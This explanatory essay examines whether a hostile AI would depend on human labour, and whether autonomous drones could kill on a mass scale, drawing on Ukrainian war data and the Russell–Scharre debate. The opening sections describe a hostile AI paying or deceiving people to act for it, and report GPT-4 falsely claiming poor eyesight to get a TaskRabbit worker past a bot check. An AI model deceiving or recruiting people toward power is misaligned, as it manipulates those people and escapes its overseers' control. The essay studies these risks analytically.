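Driverless cars can need human help with even small problems. In early 2026, Waymo was paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to close car doors that passengers had left open, because the cars can't leave with a door open.

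No company has published how much of the work of building its humanoids robots do. Figure announced in 2025 that its humanoids would help to build others, but it has not said how much they do. The Japanese manufacturer Fanuc goes further with ordinary industrial robots, and parts of its factories can reportedly make robots for up to 30 days without staff. This work is still a small part of the supply chain. South Korea, which uses industrial robots more heavily than any other country, had about one for every ten factory workers in 2023. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people.

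This dependence could shrink quickly. Most of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers grow food, teach or provide other things that only people need, so an AI would not have to replace them all. Suppose it needed 100 million capable humanoids. If shipments doubled every year from about 54,000 in 2026, the total shipped would pass 100 million in 2036. If they quadrupled every year, roughly the growth rate in early 2026, the total would pass 100 million in 2032. Growth that fast may not last, and most of the robots shipped today could not do the work.

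A more serious weakness in the argument is that a hostile AI could use people. It could pay or deceive them, or work through a government or company that believed it controlled the AI. In a 2023 test, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to persuade a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Researchers helped with the practical side, but the worker did not need to know that the customer was an AI.

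Some people will even commit arson for an employer they have never met. In May 2024, an arsonist set fire to an IKEA shop in Vilnius. Lithuanian prosecutors said that Russian military intelligence was behind the attack and that two Ukrainian teenagers had been promised €10,000 and a used BMW. An AI with money could in principle make a similar offer, but its recruits could also be caught, as these suspects were, and could tell the police about the offer.

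An AI that relied on people instead of robots would still need many of them to keep cooperating, so it could not safely kill them all. But it could do great harm or gain great power. Although the shortage of capable robots makes it doubtful that an AI could soon manage without people, it is little reason to think that people could easily stop an AI that employed them.

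## Could today's autonomous weapons kill on a mass scale?

Cheap drones already kill and maim on a large scale. Ukraine's defence ministry says Ukrainian drones killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers between January and late October 2026, about 1,000 a day (Kyiv Independent, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, 2026). But a whole country's industry built those drones, and people piloted most of them. People fear that autonomy would let a much smaller group kill and maim civilians on a similar scale.

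### The argument from scale

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the best-known version of the argument in the World Economic Forum's *Robots in war* (2016). A million Kalashnikov rifles can kill a great many people only if a million soldiers carry them, and those soldiers need a large organisation to support them. If a weapon needs no soldier, its owner can kill more people just by buying more weapons.

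Russell was also the main person behind *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film funded by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In the film, a company boss shows an audience a palm-sized drone that recognises faces and carries a small explosive charge. Unidentified attackers later use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and students. The drone was computer-generated. Russell told Crowder (2017) that the film was meant to show how autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want". Google can similarly serve a billion customers without a billion employees, because it can run the same software on as many computers as it needs.

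To kill on a mass scale, autonomous weapons have to be cheap and plentiful, find people without a pilot's help and get past defences, and a small group has to be able to launch them. The weapons don't have to be very reliable; Russell thought that 90% would do, or even 50%. He told Crowder that anyone using only a few dozen drones may as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary at tens of thousands. An attack by ten autonomous drones, such as the one a Ukrainian manufacturer described, is therefore weak evidence of whether a mass attack would work.

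### Price and production

Synced's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons & Info-Wars* (2017) reported that Russell expected such weapons to cost $20 to $50 each, which was too low for anything now in wide use. Just Security puts the price of a Ukrainian FPV drone at $300 to $400, and a terminal guidance module added another $50 to $100 in 2025. A million drones with that module would cost $350–500 million, which many governments but very few armed groups could afford.

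Ukraine made 3,000 to 5,000 FPV drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security. For 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone* (2026) projects that Ukraine will make as many as 6 million drones of all kinds. President Zelensky said in July that the country makes 10 million a year and is aiming for 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). These figures may differ partly because factories could make more drones than the government can pay for. Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones in 2026, according to Ukrainian military intelligence cited in Censor.NET's *Russia is rapidly ramping up production of FPV drones*.

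Armies use many drones for each person they kill, even when people pilot the drones. Ukrainian drones flew nearly 357,000 missions in April 2026. In March, when Russian casualties from drones were highest, they killed or severely wounded almost 34,000 soldiers. These figures suggest more than ten missions per casualty, but many missions were for scouting or were aimed at vehicles, so there were fewer attacks than that per casualty.

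Spending data support a similar conclusion. Ukraine signed drone contracts worth $7.5 billion in the first half of 2026, and its drones killed or seriously wounded 193,500 Russian soldiers by mid-July, according to *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* (Hodunova, 2026). That is about $39,000 per casualty, roughly 100 times the price of an FPV drone. This figure isn't the price of killing one person, since the same drones also destroyed equipment and some had not been delivered yet.

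### Who chose the victims

Drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine. Latvian intelligence put their share of deaths and injuries at 70–80% in January 2026, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). By Ukraine's count, drones caused about 71% of Russian losses in September. Ukrainian units earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them a reason to exaggerate, although the ministry says officials check a video of each one.

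Short-range drones are also killing more civilians. They killed 418 and injured 2,437 in the first half of 2026, compared with 218 and 1,511 a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). Those 418 deaths were 30% of the civilian deaths the UN documented. In July, short-range drones killed at least 111 civilians, a record, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target*.

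Human operators usually chose these victims by watching them on video. For *Deadly Drones* (2025), the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine examined more than 100 videos from Russian drones in the Kherson region and interviewed survivors. Operators attacked cyclists, buses, ambulances and people in their gardens. One 68-year-old man pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands to show he was unarmed, but the operator dropped a munition on him. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89 per cent of the casualties.

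These attacks show what a cheap drone can do to civilians when its pilot is willing to kill them, but they aren't evidence that a machine can do it alone. However, the UN mission also found that some operators seemed to attack the first moving vehicle they saw, a rule that software could already follow. Software's inability to distinguish a soldier from a civilian is a serious problem for an army that obeys the law, but not for an attacker who doesn't care who dies.

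The big long-range drones are an even poorer test of autonomy, because most Shahed-type drones fly to coordinates that people entered before launch. Russia launched at least 57,549 long-range drones in the first ten months of 2026, according to Censor.NET's *How the battle for Ukraine’s skies changed in 2026* (2026). In October 2025, when Russia launched about 5,300, the UN recorded at least 148 civilian deaths from all weapons, according to UN News (2025). Even if the drones had caused all of those deaths, that would be one death for every 36 drones launched.

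The low ratio of deaths to drones is partly due to air defences and shelters, and partly to Russia's choice of targets, which included many power stations. Drones that hunted people could kill far more. So the Shahed campaign doesn't set an upper limit on how many people autonomous weapons could kill, though it does show that we shouldn't assume one death per drone.

### Finding people without a pilot

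Software that detects a human figure in a picture is free and widely available. Picking out a particular person or group is much harder. Russell, interviewed by Space War, worries about weapons programmed to kill anyone of a certain age, sex, ethnicity or religion. There is no public evidence that any weapon has done this. A drone's camera often gets only a small, blurred view of a face, and a person's appearance doesn't reliably show their religion.

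Walls are a more basic obstacle. Most people are indoors for much of the day, and others hide once an attack starts. Armies haven't shown that small drones can, by themselves, blast holes in buildings throughout a city for other drones to fly through, as they do in *Slaughterbots*. In frontline parts of Ukraine, residents listen for drones before going out, and some avoid travelling by car. These precautions save lives but make it hard to work, buy food or see a doctor. Danielle Bell, who leads the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, says in the mission's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that many civilians describe "feeling hunted". A weapon could therefore terrorise a whole city while killing a small share of its people.

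### Interceptors and nets

In 2017 Russell knew of no effective defence against swarms. Ukraine has since shown that a country can stop most large attack drones.

| Period in 2026 | Drones counted | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June, during mass attacks | Shahed-type and others | 90% |
| October | Shahed-type only | 75% |
| 22–28 November | Shahed-type, other attack drones and decoys | 83% |

These Ukrainian figures come from Censor.NET's *Air defense intercepted nearly 5,300 missiles and drones in June* (2026), UA.NEWS's *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The counts aren't fully comparable because they cover different types of drone. Still, Ukraine's air defense did suffer a setback in the summer, when Russia began using many more jet-powered drones. In October,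 Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of jet-powered drones, a share that rose to 77% by late November.

Small changes in these percentages matter a lot. If defenders stop 75% of drones instead of 90%, two and a half times as many get through.

Interceptor drones accounted for 70% of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region in February 2026, according to Just Security, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine puts their success rate above 60%. Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day. At a 60% success rate, those could stop 600 drones a day, about three times the average of 189 that Russia launched. But attacks come in waves. In its largest, on 13–14 May, Russia launched 1,567 drones and 56 missiles, according to Kyiv Independent's *Record number of Ukrainian drones launched at Russia* (2026). Interceptors also have to be close enough and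 fast enough to catch their targets.

Business Standard's *Russia says it shot down record 1,336 Ukrainian drones in overnight attacks* (2026) quotes Thomas Withington of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, on Russia's defences. His rule of thumb is that about 10% of drones get through, so launching more means more hits. The share would presumably rise if an attack were large enough to exhaust the defenders' interceptors.

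Small drones near the front are harder to stop because they appear with little warning. Ukraine has hung nets over roads and posted soldiers to shoot drones down, yet civilian deaths from short-range drones nearly doubled in a year. Jamming, another common defence, would do little against an autonomous drone that navigates by camera.

Crowder suggested to Russell that defenders could launch their own swarms. Russell replied that defenders would have to station these swarms almost everywhere someone might attack. Ukraine has partly done this, but only after years of war and with a nationwide network of sensors and crews. Most cities elsewhere have nothing comparable, so Ukraine's interception rates are a poor guide to how well those cities would defend against a surprise attack.

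### A million drones need a lot of room

The World Economic Forum (2022) published a warning that special-purpose chips could allow autonomous weapons only a few centimetres across, small enough for a million to fit in one shipping container. According to the warning, full autonomy at the time still required quadcopters about 50 cm wide. Most drones in Ukraine are still far larger than those in the film. A million drones that each took up a space 50 cm square and 15 cm high would fill more than 500 large containers. Chips have become smaller and more efficient since 2022, but a tiny drone also has a tiny battery, which limits its range and payload.

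In Ukraine's best-known covert drone attack, in June 2025, its security service attacked bombers at several Russian air bases with 117 drones it had smuggled into the country. The attack did great damage to expensive aircraft, but it took a professional intelligence service about 18 months to prepare, and Zelensky said each drone had its own pilot.

Autonomy would remove most of the pilots, but people would still have to store, charge, arm and launch the drones. If that took ten minutes per drone, preparing a million would keep about 80 people busy for a year. That is far fewer than a million soldiers, so Russell is right that autonomy would reduce the number of people needed. But an organisation that could buy, hide and maintain a million drones would not be small, and it would be difficult to keep secret.

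### Armed groups and criminals

Drones have spread well beyond Ukraine and Russia. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that they killed 1,000 civilians in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Both the Sudanese army and its opponent, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, use them. In December 2025, strikes blamed on the paramilitaries hit a kindergarten and then a hospital in the town of Kalogi. The World Health Organization counted 114 dead, including 63 children.

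Governments do much of the killing elsewhere. Myanmar's junta buys thousands of drones from Russia and China and has used them to bomb schools, hospitals and monasteries. In Haiti, the authorities have used explosive drones against gangs in strikes that also killed civilians, including children.

There is no confirmed case of an armed group or criminal gang using a weapon that selected its own targets, but several have used armed drones. Islamic State dropped grenades from small, remotely piloted drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In January 2018, 13 armed drones attacked two Russian bases in Syria. Russia blamed rebels and said the drones followed preset coordinates. Mexican drug cartels and armed groups in Colombia also use explosive drones, generally flown by a remote pilot.

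That is what we would expect from Russell's own reasoning, because groups launching a few drones at a time have little need for autonomy. The lack of autonomous attacks by such groups is therefore weak evidence that they couldn't carry one out. Recognition software is easy to obtain. Getting enough drones is harder, but the Rapid Support Forces show how a non-state group can partly overcome this obstacle. They control territory and, according to UN experts and others, have received weapons from abroad.

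### Compared with older ways of killing

Modern states have never needed autonomy to kill very large numbers of people.

| Attack | Weapons and effort | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | About 280 American bombers in one night | About 100,000 |
| Halabja, Iraq, 1988 | Chemical weapons dropped by Iraqi aircraft | 3,200–5,000 |
| Rwanda, 1994 | Machetes, clubs and guns, used by perhaps 200,000 people over 100 days | At least 500,000 |
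| Tokyo underground, 1995 | Sarin released by a cult that had built its own chemical plant | 14 |
| Ukraine, 13–14 May 2026 | 1,567 drones and 56 missiles | At least 24 in Kyiv |
| Komyshuvakha, Ukraine, 2 November 2026 | Several bombs | 72 |

Blick's *Diese Uno-Bilanz zu getöteten Zivilisten ist schockierend* (2026) reports the deaths in Komyshuvakha. So few bombs killed so many people partly because they had gathered there for humanitarian aid. Bombs also carry far more explosive than small drones. In October 2026, Russian glide bombs killed 92 civilians and wounded 331, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). About 22% of these casualties died, compared with 15% of those from short-range drones in the first half of the year.

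Drones do better when compared with artillery. In the First World War, armies fired about 1.5 billion shells, and artillery caused perhaps 60% of some 30 million military casualties. That is roughly 80 shells per casualty, far more than the ten or so drone missions per casualty in Ukraine. But the shells were often fired to keep soldiers in their trenches, and modern artillery is more accurate.

A few people could kill a great many long before autonomous weapons existed. The crews that bombed Tokyo numbered about 3,000, or one for every 33 people killed, but they needed an air force with bases and thousands of ground staff. The killers in Rwanda had much simpler weapons, but a great many people had to take part. Autonomous weapons would be most dangerous if they let someone with neither an air force nor thousands of willing killers do comparable harm, which nobody has come close to doing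 with drones.

### Are drone swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at CNAS, called *Slaughterbots* "very much science fiction" in a CNAS article (2017). Mind Matters (2018) reports that he agreed the basic technology existed, but he disputed four assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that there would be no effective defence, that governments couldn't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks.

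Some of Scharre's objections have held up better than others. Governments now buy small lethal drones by the million, though they buy them for battlefields and people fly most of them remotely. Defences work well against large drones but much less well against small ones near the front. Armed groups have bought or built many drones without access to the most advanced military models. Scharre still seems right about terrorists, whose attacks have involved dozens of drones at most.

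Russell's position holds even without terrorists, because a government could also use such weapons. He told Breaking Defense in 2019 that full autonomy "creates cheap, scalable weapons of mass destruction". In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he and Kallenborn, a specialist in drone warfare, discussed the same danger and how hard it is to establish who was behind an attack.

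A UN commission defined weapons of mass destruction in 1948 as nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, plus any future weapons with a comparable destructive effect. Today's drones are not comparable to a nuclear bomb. It is less clear whether they are comparable to chemical weapons, which count even though a typical chemical attack kills far fewer people than the bombing of a city. A swarm of 10,000 drones that could hunt people by itself might well qualify as a weapon of mass destruction, but nobody is known to have built one. *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) says that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones could plausibly be operating on a battlefield within the next few years.

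Russell sees the ban on chemical weapons as a model for controlling autonomous weapons. Recipes for chemical weapons are easy to find, but the treaty keeps large quantities off the market, partly because chemical companies have to check who is buying. Drones would be harder to control. Ukraine and Russia depend on millions of them, whereas no army openly depends on chemical weapons. A cheap computer and new software may also be enough to turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one, so an inspector couldn't tell how many drones needed a pilot just by counting them.
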